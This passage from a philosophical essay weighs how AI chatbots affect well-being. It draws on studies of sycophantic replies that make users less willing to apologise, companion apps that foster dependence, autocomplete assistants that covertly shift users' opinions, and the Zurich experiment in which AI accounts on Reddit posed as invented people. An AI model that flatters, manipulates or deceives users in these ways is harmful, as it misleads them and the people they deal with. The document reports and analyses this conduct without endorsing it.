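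Positive illusions may also have drawbacks later. In *Positive Illusions About the Self*, Robins and Beer (2001) followed college students and found that overestimating their academic ability was linked to feeling good in the short term, but that students who did so lost self-esteem and interest in their studies over time. Taylor and Brown were describing mild illusions that people mostly maintain for themselves and that other people's reactions keep within limits. A chatbot that praises everything provides no such limit. The research gives some support to encouraging people who have already made a reasonable decision, but little to routinely telling users that they are right.

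### The person who gets no apology

Suppose Jo tells her friend Nadia in confidence that she is looking for another job, and Nadia tells a colleague. Jo is furious. Nadia asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong, and it says that she was only being open and that Jo is overreacting. Nadia doesn't apologise, and the two stop having lunch together.

Most of what Cheng and colleagues measured concerns people in Jo's position. When participants wrote to the other person in their dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The study measured intentions and practice messages, so nobody knows how many real apologies were lost. But if the same difference held in real disputes like Nadia's, one in four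 people in Jo's position would miss an apology or admission of fault because of the flattery.

Jo is probably worse off on any of the three accounts. She feels hurt for longer, doesn't get the apology she wants, and may lose a friend. Nadia's approval doesn't count against this, even if she would still approve after learning all the facts. Jo may not know that Nadia consulted the chatbot. She never used it herself, so she had no chance to rate it, and a study of users alone would miss the harm to her.

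That Nadia became less willing to apologise doesn't settle whether the chatbot also harmed her. On an experiential account, the chatbot spared her an unpleasant conversation and gave her the sort of comment that, as Perry puts it in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, "makes us feel good". On this account, it harmed her only if she later missed Jo enough to outweigh those benefits.

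On a preference-based account, the answer depends on why she asked, as it did for Owen. The flattery harmed her if she wanted an impartial opinion for its own sake, or if she wanted to keep Jo's friendship and the flattery made that less likely. But if she only wanted someone to take her side, and would have wanted this even knowing that the chatbot takes everyone's side, her approval is informed and, on this account, the flattery itself did not harm her. Cheng and colleagues' finding that people call these models objective suggests that many users are not like this, but it doesn't show how many.

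An objective-list theorist is more likely to find an immediate loss. The chatbot has made it harder for Nadia to see that she betrayed a confidence, and Hooker especially values that kind of self-knowledge. Fletcher, who counts virtue as a good, could add that she is worse off for being less ready to make amends. If Nadia had done nothing wrong, though, the chatbot's answer would have been true, and a model designed to criticise her would have left her with a false belief.

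## Comforting dependence and adaptive preferences

Ruth's approval is harder to explain away than Nadia's or Owen's. Suppose she knows that her chatbot is a program, that it would be as warm to anyone, and that nobody is there to miss her, but she likes the talks anyway. She has a comforting dependence, meaning reliance on an AI system that the user finds soothing and does not want to give up. If her approval is suspect, it is because of how she came to have it. People who have lost something often come to want what is left, and Ruth began to want these talks after her closest friend moved away.

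### The fox, the widows and the brick carrier

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone formed it by adjusting to limited options. Satisfying such a preference may not show that the person is doing well. Jon Elster made the idea prominent, taking it from the fable of a fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, Elster uses the fable to criticize utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On their view, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

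Elster contrasts the fox with someone who deliberately reshapes her own desires. The fox changes his mind without being aware of it. Elster thinks such changes usually lower the value a person places on what is out of reach, whereas deliberate effort tends to raise the value placed on what is within reach. Suppose the fox values grapes at 8 and blackberries at 5. If he comes to value grapes at 3, he will prefer the blackberries but enjoy them no more than before. If he instead cultivates a taste for blackberries and comes to value them at 7, he will still know that grapes are better, but he will enjoy the blackberries more.

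Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have gone without for so long that they expect very little. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Sen's explanation is that the widows had learned not to regard their condition as something to complain about, rather than that they were healthier.

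Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue against measuring welfare by satisfied preferences. Jayamma, a woman in her *Women and Human Development* (2000), carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years. She earned less than the men and could never be promoted, and she accepted this as the way things were. A theory that relies on her preferences gives little reason to object to her treatment at the kiln, because she had learned to want little from working there and from the society around her. Nussbaum's list of capabilities is a standard that doesn't depend on whether Jayamma complains.

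*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* applies these ideas to young people who turned down higher education. It separates Elster's worry about rationalising after the fact from Sen and Nussbaum's worry about self-abnegation. Ruth could be rationalising if she tells herself that an evening with her sister would only be dull, or abnegating herself if she thinks that a woman of her age shouldn't expect visitors.

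In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. On an experiential account, he is better off for changing his mind because he no longer longs for the grapes, unless it also stops him from looking for a way to reach them. An objective-list theorist can say that he still lacks whatever was good about the grapes. The case is harder for preference-based accounts, which have to explain why some satisfied preferences count for less than others.

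### Is the fault in the history or in the content?

Elster objects to how adaptive preferences arise. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey describes this as the objection that such preferences aren't autonomous, and notes that several later writers have made it too.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader rejects the view that adaptive preferences generally show a lack of autonomy. She argues that poor women often know exactly what they are giving up and choose as well as anyone could in their position. A mother who eats last so that her children get enough has not lost her autonomy. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive when it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if those conditions improved and the person thought it over.

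The two approaches disagree about harmless adaptations. Suppose Ruth took up crosswords because she couldn't afford to go out, and came to think, without noticing the change, that theatres were stuffy. Elster would be suspicious of this preference, but Khader wouldn't, because nobody needs the theatre for basic flourishing. On Khader's approach, whether Ruth's chatbot use is a problem depends on whether she has enough human company. If she sees her sister twice a week and talks to a chatbot on the other evenings, Khader would find little to object to, however the habit began.

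### In defence of adapting

La Fontaine ends his version of the fable of the fox and the grapes by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. Elster prints the verse at the head of his chapter, next to the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what we cannot change. Someone who goes on longing for what she can't have is usually worse off than someone who stops, and few people consider acceptance after a bereavement a defect.

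Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He judges a preference by whether the person who has it approves of it. This test also answers the worry that all preferences adapt to something. People come to like the food they grew up with and the work available in their town, and they usually choose partners from among the people they meet. If adjusting to limited options discredited a preference, hardly any would be left. However, a person's appraisals can adapt along with her preferences, which weakens Bruckner's proposal. Jayamma, for example, might have approved of her own acceptance of low pay.

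Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that being adaptive makes no difference to how much a preference matters. If Jayamma's situation is bad, something else must explain why. This seems right about what makes her badly off, but the history of a preference can still matter as evidence. Ruth's liking for the chatbot shows that she prefers it to an empty room, but it is much weaker evidence of how she would compare it with company, because she has had so little company.

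Elizabeth Barnes gives the strongest warning against using the idea of adaptive preferences carelessly. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they don't wish to be non-disabled, and outsiders often attribute this to adaptation. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes objects that this explanation assumes disability makes people worse off, which is what the testimony disputes. The same reasoning could dismiss the contentment of any group whose lives an outsider considers inferior. A psychologist who finds it sad to talk to a program could attribute every user's happiness to adaptation, and nothing a user said could change the psychologist's mind.

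### How Ruth came to want the chatbot

Ruth's options shrank when her friend moved away, before she opened the app. Many users are in a similar position. CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions, found that 40 per cent of people who use AI for this sort of relationship say they are always or often lonely, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. The chatbot didn't cause Ruth's loss, and that evening it gave her another option.

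But Ruth's options weren't as limited as the fox's, since she could ring her sister. Elster thinks that if a person wants to do something and is free to do otherwise, necessity can't have shaped the want. For that to apply, though, Ruth would have to know that she is free. If she wrongly believes that her sister is too busy to talk, she may be adjusting to a limit that doesn't exist, and she could find that out with one phone call.

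The product may then have narrowed her options further. Suppose her sister used to call on Tuesdays, but Ruth let the phone ring because she was talking to the chatbot, and after a few months her sister stopped trying. Ruth now has fewer alternatives than when she started, partly because of the chatbot. She would still have the Tuesday calls if it had been designed to pause when the phone rang. If her sister had stopped calling for reasons of her own, the chatbot would not have caused this loss.

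By the test John Christman proposes in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Ruth's desire is autonomous if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may interfere with her ability to reflect. In later work, Christman asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire after thinking about how it arose.

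Suppose Ruth learns that she turned to the chatbot because she missed her friend, that she stopped answering her sister because the chatbot took less effort, and that the company gave it a warm manner because warm versions brought people back. She might accept the first explanation as ordinary and be dismayed by the second. The third might make her angry without making her want the talks any less. It would then be unclear whether she passes Christman's test, because she still has the preference but resents how it was formed. If she talks through her feelings with the chatbot, and it assures her that she has nothing to regret, her reflection may not meet his conditions at all.

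Passing the test would show that the preference is Ruth's own, but not that she is doing well, except on a view like Sumner's, which measures well-being by informed and autonomous satisfaction. She could knowingly accept every step and still be lonelier than she would have been otherwise.

### When someone profits from the adaptation

A companion company earns money from a user's preference for its companion, through subscriptions or time spent, and it can measure which designs strengthen that preference. By contrast, nobody gains when the fox decides that the grapes are sour, and Jayamma's employer gained from her low expectations but didn't test which working conditions made women most content. The company can strengthen the preference without intending to. Carroll and colleagues argue that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing them.

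A company that profits when users love its companion has a reason to produce that preference, and little reason to remind Ruth that her sister might be at home. This affects how much weight to give the company's reports that users love the companion. Profit doesn't make the preference itself bad, since bakers also profit from people's taste for bread.

### What a month with a chatbot does

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In the version published in 2026, they report that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that users felt momentary relief over a week of use. On an experiential account, this is a benefit. But loneliness can grow over time even if each conversation relieves it. If Ruth's loneliness falls from 50 to 44 during a conversation on the first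 day, and from 58 to 52 during one a month later, each conversation has helped by 6 points, but she is lonelier than when she began.

Comparisons over several weeks are less favourable to chatbots. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student chosen at random, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. New students are surrounded by other people looking for friends, so it is easy to find them a stranger to text, but Ruth may not have that alternative.

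Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran the trial that best fits her situation. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. The first group ended up lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial had 12,365 participants, and the first group rated their conversations as pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination and make people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone.

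This is close to the case of the pleasant evenings whose bad effects come later, and because the researchers assigned people at random, the loneliness can't simply have caused the chatbot use. There are two reasons for caution. First, a trial of this size can detect very small effects. Its plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, calculated that even 8,000 participants would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which few people would notice in their own lives. Second, the participants talked to an AI because the researchers asked them to, and people who seek out a companion on their own might respond differently.

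### Wanting it more and liking it less

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied dependence directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper reported some advantages for voice, but the revised version reports no significant effects of any condition on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

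People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes whichever group they were in. Heavy use may harm people, people who are already struggling may use chatbots heavily, or both. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, and Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, which may in turn have made loneliness worse. The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so it can't show what an hour every evening does to someone like Ruth.

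Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects its users. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make one model more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults had short conversations with an assigned version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

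Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in addiction the wanting can continue after the liking has faded. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. About half of the change came from people finding the warm models less engaging, and the rest from people finding the cold ones more engaging. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer models.

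So one sign of attachment grew while enjoyment faded, but the others are less clear. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They felt less understood by the AI over the month. When the study ended, 44 per cent chose to say goodbye to the AI, but overall the warm models didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. However, people who had used the warm models were about 6 points keener on having AI companionship in future.

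Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23 per cent of individuals, which they treat as a sign of developing dependence. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the randomised comparison is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm model instead of political ones with a cold model.

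None of this made people noticeably healthier or less lonely. Warm models did no better or worse than cold ones on emotional or social health. After a month, people who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed British policy debates, but they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have displaced something more beneficial without doing direct harm. Whether this counts as harm depends on which group is the baseline, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a single conversation or a full month.

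### Which account each measure serves

These studies measured different things, and a result that matters a great deal on one account of well-being may matter little on another.

| Measure | Account it serves best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mood just after a conversation | Experiential | Lower mood between conversations |
| Loneliness and depression over weeks | Experiential | Losses that nobody feels |
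| Life satisfaction | Preference-based, especially Sumner's version | Standards that have themselves adapted |
| Wish for more AI companionship, or the price of giving it up | Preference-based, counting actual wants | Wants that the product created |
| Dinners alone and meetings with friends | Objective-list | Whether the company was any good |

Sadness at parting is hard to place in the table. It is unpleasant, so it counts against the chatbot on an experiential account, but people are also sad to part from friends. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o clearly wanted to keep it, but their distress doesn't show whether it had been good for them.

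Fréget and colleagues planned to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a week. Their plan allows that this price could rise even if well-being doesn't. An economist would record a benefit or a loss depending on whether they looked only at the price or only at the dinners.

### Telling a good adaptation from a bad one

Walter, a hypothetical user, is housebound and has outlived his friends. A chatbot raises his wellbeing in the evenings from 2 to 5, and nobody would have visited or phoned him otherwise. His preference for the chatbot is fully adaptive, but he has lost nothing by having it. An objective-list theorist may regret that he has no friends and think that the town should send someone to visit, but taking away the chatbot wouldn't give him a friend. The adaptation would become bad for him if a neighbour offered to visit on Thursdays and he refused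 because he had come to think of visitors as a nuisance.

The two situations differ in whether the preference still responds to better options when they appear. Researchers could test this without assuming that chatbots are second-rate, which answers part of Barnes's worry. They could offer lonely users regular company, let them try it for a few weeks so that it no longer felt awkward, and then let them choose. They would need to measure loneliness on ordinary mornings as well as straight after a conversation. Li and colleagues' trial came close to this, but each student either texted a person or talked to the chatbot, not both. Those who had texted a person were more likely to carry on.

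Some people would go back to the chatbot. If Ruth spent a month of evenings with her sister and another with the chatbot, and still preferred the chatbot, an objective-list theorist might think she was making a mistake. But it would be much harder to say that she preferred it only because she had nothing else.

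## Unnoticed persuasion, and whether it harms or only wrongs

In unnoticed persuasion, an AI system changes someone's beliefs or attitudes without the person recognising it. Farid doesn't know that the writing assistant changed his mind about the congestion charge, so he can't make the kind of comparison Ruth can make between an evening with the chatbot and one with her sister. Researchers have produced unnoticed persuasion in experiments, though the average effect is smaller than in Farid's invented case.

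### Half a point on a five-point scale

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social and political questions. Some wrote unaided, while others saw autocomplete suggestions from a model that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the model suggested text saying that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

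*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in education. On a 1-to-5 scale, those who saw biased AI suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than those who wrote alone. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less. So the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect, and writing with them seems to add to it.

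In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Opinions again moved towards the model's side, but not in the control group.

On this scale, 3 means "not sure". If Farid went from 4 to 2, he moved four times as far as the average of half a point. But that average could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in four moved as far as Farid and the rest didn't move, so we can't tell from it how many people changed their minds enough to worry about.

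Roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor telling them immediately afterwards reduced the effect. Telling them afterwards may have failed because people cannot undo an influence once they learn of it, or because they looked again at the reasons they wrote down and still found them convincing. Only the second explanation would involve a kind of endorsement on reflection. The experiments measured opinions soon after writing, so nobody knows whether the change lasts.

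### How a writer can agree with every sentence

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that took one side. They then replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking. Suggestions usually appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writers had worked out what to say next. The writers then stopped looking for ideas of their own and considered whether they agreed with the suggestion. They felt in control throughout because they could always reject a suggestion or change it later.

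This control is real but narrower than it seems. Suppose Farid could think of four good reasons for the congestion charge and four against. If the assistant suggests only reasons against, and he accepts the ones he agrees with, its suggestions will tilt his letter against the charge, even though he checked each sentence and considers none of them false. In records of 1,291 writing sessions, Bhat and colleagues found that people were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had suggested it, and that they wrote more about it in their own words.

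Some of the people the researchers interviewed noticed the change during the replay and didn't mind. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another saw that he had moved away from a neutral position and said he was fine with it. But the researchers waited until after the interview to reveal that they had made the assistant take a side, so these writers approved without knowing a fact that might have changed their minds.

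### Seeming more extreme than you are

Even if Farid's opinion had stayed the same, readers of his letter might have misunderstood it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph about each of three political proposals. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote another version based on the writer's rating of the proposal, her notes or her full paragraph. Nobody had told these models to favour a side. The researchers asked writers to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, then choose between the two. Writers edited it in only 23 per cent of cases and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent.

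More than 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs. With AI, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme. Readers' impressions also matched what writers had said about themselves less closely with AI, which suggests that the AI hadn't merely found better words for how strongly people felt.

Writers welcomed some of these changes. They rated the idea of AI making them seem clearer at 81 out of 100, but the idea of it making them seem more extreme at only 35, and about 69 per cent objected to seeming more extreme. Every writer made three choices, so the objectors made about 69 per cent of all choices. Writers preferred the AI's version in 63 per cent of choices, so at least 32 per cent of all choices must have been cases where an objector preferred it (69 + 63 − 100). Those paragraphs will not all have exaggerated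 the writer's position, because 4.5 points is only an average.

To test whether these writers simply didn't know about the AI's effect, Röttger and colleagues showed new participants a pop-up warning before they edited and again before they chose. Some warnings mentioned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's version or preferred it, so the researchers think ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

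This is convincing as far as ignorance of the general tendency goes, but a writer can believe that AI often exaggerates and still think the paragraph in front of her is fine. A better test would show her how strangers had rated her own two paragraphs, then ask her to choose again.

The researchers also tried to reduce the exaggeration. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't work. They then trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find each AI draft and another to predict how extreme readers would find the writer's own text. Choosing the draft with the closest predicted rating to the writer's text cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, and the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent. The new drafts did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable, which probably explains why writers preferred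 them less often.

So writers may face a trade-off between sounding impressive and sounding like themselves. If Farid saw the figures for his own letter and decided that the extra clarity was worth 4 points of exaggeration, a preference-based account would count him as worse off in one respect but better off overall. Writers in the experiment couldn't make that decision. Some warnings mentioned both the welcome and unwelcome effects, but no writer knew how much exaggeration they were accepting for how much clarity. Those who would have chosen differently with that information lost something they cared about and failed to act on that preference. The experiments don't show how many such writers there were.

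Writers also can't accept this drawback on behalf of their readers. In a later experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than unaided ones. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and not significant where it had changed them least. AI changed impressions most when the original was weak, so part of the difference may come from replacing poor writing. Even so, a reader of Farid's letter could be responding to confidence that Farid doesn't have.

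### Wrongs that leave people no worse off

Suppose Farid's own change of mind has no bad effects on him. He sends the letter, the newspaper doesn't print it, and he forgets about the charge. He might still object to what the assistant did, but he would be complaining of a wrong rather than a harm.

Joel Feinberg develops this distinction in *Harm to Others* (1984). In his terms, you harm people by setting back their interests, and you wrong them by violating their rights without justification or excuse. He thinks the criminal law should be concerned with conduct that does both. He accepts that you can wrong someone without leaving them worse off on balance, as when a broken promise happens to benefit the person who relied on it. But he thinks most wrongs set back some interest, even if it is only the interest in liberty.

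Arthur Ripstein offers a harder case in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). While you are out, someone enters your home without damaging the lock and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets and wears a hairnet, so he leaves no trace. You lose nothing and never find out, but he has still wronged you, because he used your home without your permission. Feinberg could reply that the nap sets back your interest in deciding who enters. But if that interest is only in people not entering without permission, calling the nap a harm adds nothing to calling it a trespass.

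Hooker could still call the influence a small harm because it reduces Farid's autonomy. A desire theorist could too, if Farid wanted to make up his own mind. On an experiential account, or on Fletcher's list, which leaves out autonomy, any complaint Farid has must be that he was wronged, not harmed.

Unlike a home, though, a mind is open to influence all the time. Farid's parents, his friends and the newspapers he happened to read have already shaped his opinions a great deal, mostly without his noticing. If every unnoticed influence were a trespass, a friend would wrong him whenever he picked up her enthusiasm without noticing.

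The narrower claim that the assistant exceeded Farid's permission is more plausible. He asked it to help him say what he thought, and it changed what he thought instead. Letting a plumber in to mend the sink doesn't give him permission to read your letters, even if they contain nothing private. The enthusiastic friend has not exceeded any such permission, and neither has a newspaper columnist whom Farid reads because he wants to hear arguments.

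### What makes an influence manipulative

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz contrasts manipulation with coercion. A mugger takes away the option of keeping both your money and your life, whereas a manipulator leaves your options alone but interferes with how you choose between them or form your preferences. Raz thinks both coercion and manipulation express disregard for the person, whatever the consequences. On Raz's view, Farid could have a complaint even if his opinion had barely changed.

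According to Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), someone acts manipulatively when she tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what she herself considers ideal. Such ideals include beliefs that fit the evidence and emotions that fit the situation. A doctor who frightens a patient about a danger she sincerely thinks is serious is not manipulating him, but a salesman who frightens a customer with an invented danger is.

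In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, and emphasise that the influence must be hidden. This definition fits a company that builds a political slant into autocomplete and relies on tired writers accepting fluent sentences.

It fits an accidental slant less well. Farid's assistant may lean against congestion charges only because many people complained about them in its training data. In that case nobody intended to influence him, so nobody manipulated him as Noggle or Susser and his colleagues define manipulation. Similarly, a branch that falls through his roof does not trespass. But the company's position changes if it discovers the slant and decides to leave it in. The company may also wrong users by not checking for a slant, if they are entitled to reasonable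 care over how its product affects their opinions.

### Persuaded of something true

A good test for these theories is a case in which persuasion leaves someone with a true belief. Suppose the council's figures correctly show that the congestion charge would push traffic onto a road beside a school. A company knows this and secretly designs its assistant to turn people against the charge.

In one version, the assistant suggests a sentence that cites the figures. Farid reads it, sees the point and would still accept it after careful thought. He has learned something, so an objective-list theorist would say he is better off in this respect. In the other version, the assistant suggests a polished sentence about unfairness to ordinary drivers. Farid comes to believe the charge is a bad idea, which we can suppose is true, but he couldn't explain why to a neighbour. One writer interviewed by Bhat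 and colleagues similarly said he began to believe the suggestions because their vocabulary made them sound like the work of someone who had researched the topic.

The second version wrongs Farid on all three theories of manipulation, even though his belief is true. The company bypassed his judgement, tried to give him a belief that didn't rest on evidence, and exploited a weakness he wasn't aware of. It can't defend itself by saying it was right about the charge, because it would have used the same method if it had been wrong.

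The first version is much less objectionable. On Noggle's view it isn't manipulative, as long as the company sincerely thinks the figures should persuade people. Citing them doesn't exploit a weakness either. The remaining objection is that the company secretly chose which facts Farid would see. Barristers also choose which facts to present, but everyone in court knows which side they represent.

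Telling Farid which side the assistant was on would therefore remove much of the wrong. It might not reduce the effect on Farid's opinion, because the participants whom Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned changed their opinions just as much as those who weren't warned. If the new belief were false or led to a bad decision, the harm could remain despite a warning. Some of the wrong might remain too, since someone who knows that an assistant is biased may still not notice that it has changed her opinion.

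### Arguments from people who didn't exist

Unlike the participants in these experiments, members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView had not agreed to take part in a study. They post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model estimated the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts so that the reply could be tailored to them.

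The moderators disclosed this in April 2025 in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that the AI's comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human comments did.

Members of the forum had noticed that their views had changed, and had awarded the accounts more than 100 deltas, but they were mistaken about the source. They objected only when they learned what it was, and many were furious. As Nagel argued about betrayal, such a discovery seems to upset people because something was already wrong before they made it.

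Some of them were probably harmed as well. Someone persuaded by a fake survivor's testimony was misled about who was talking to him, and may have given the argument more weight than it deserved. Other comments may have contained good arguments and no invented biography, leaving the poster with a better-supported opinion. That poster could still object, because the forum's rules required members to disclose AI-generated comments and he had offered his opinion for discussion with people, not for an experiment.

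According to the moderators, the university replied that the project had produced important insights and that its risks, such as trauma, were minimal. That reply addresses a complaint about harm, but the moderators mainly objected to deception and lack of consent, which low risk doesn't justify. The researchers' more relevant defence was that asking for consent would have spoiled the study, and that society needs to know what a malicious group could do with the same tools. On Feinberg's definition, a good enough justification would mean they hadn't wronged anyone. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. That method can't show how people respond in a live debate, but it makes the secrecy harder to justify. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team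 decided not to publish.

### Where European law requires harm

The European Union's AI Act, like Feinberg's account, requires both a wrong and a harm. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, sets out four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they show how the Commission reads the ban. The last column of the table applies the four conditions to an assistant that a company has deliberately slanted against the congestion charge.

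| Condition | The Commission's reading | The slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Applies to providers and to those who use the system professionally | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Can include influence on opinions that people are unaware of, even if no human intended it | Probably met |
| The techniques materially distort behaviour | People's ability to make an informed decision falls substantially, and they decide differently as a result | Doubtful if opinions move by half a point |
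| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Serious effects on physical or psychological health, or on financial or economic interests | Not met in Farid's case |

The European Commission gives the protection of autonomy as one reason for the ban in Article 5(1)(a). But the third condition already covers impaired autonomy. If impaired autonomy also counted as significant harm, the fourth condition, which requires such harm, would add nothing. So the ban does not apply when an AI system bypasses someone's judgement unless the system also causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm of another kind to that person or someone else.

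The harm need not have happened yet, and the Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time before anyone notices it. Its example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. Ruth's fondness for her evening talks is far less serious. Much of what an objective-list theorist worries about, such as lost self-knowledge or a fading friendship, would not count either unless it damaged someone's health or finances.

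Small effects on many people are difficult to fit into this test. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers who ran the autocomplete study, told Science News that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to decide an election. The Commission accepts that individual harms can combine with wider harms to society, but it holds that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. An assistant that moved each voter slightly could change an election result without seriously harming any one of them.

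The high bar helps protect ordinary products from large fines. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says that authorities should therefore interpret it narrowly. Every writing assistant has to suggest one phrase rather than another, so a ban on all unnoticed influence would put almost any of them at risk of these fines.

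Some other European rules are stricter because they don't require significant harm. Broadcasters may not use any subliminal techniques in advertising, and consumer law bars traders from misleading people in ways likely to make them buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. But Farid wasn't watching an advert or buying anything when the assistant changed his mind, so neither rule applies to his case.

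## The paternalism objection to overriding user satisfaction

The AI Act leaves most endorsed and unnoticed effects alone, so it is largely up to companies to address them. Suppose they do, and Owen's assistant stops praising weak plans, while Ruth's chatbot suggests after an hour that she ring her sister. Ruth is annoyed. She knows what the chatbot is, likes her evenings with it, and never asked for the company's opinion of them. She accuses the company of paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's judgement for their own good.

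### What Ruth can say to the company

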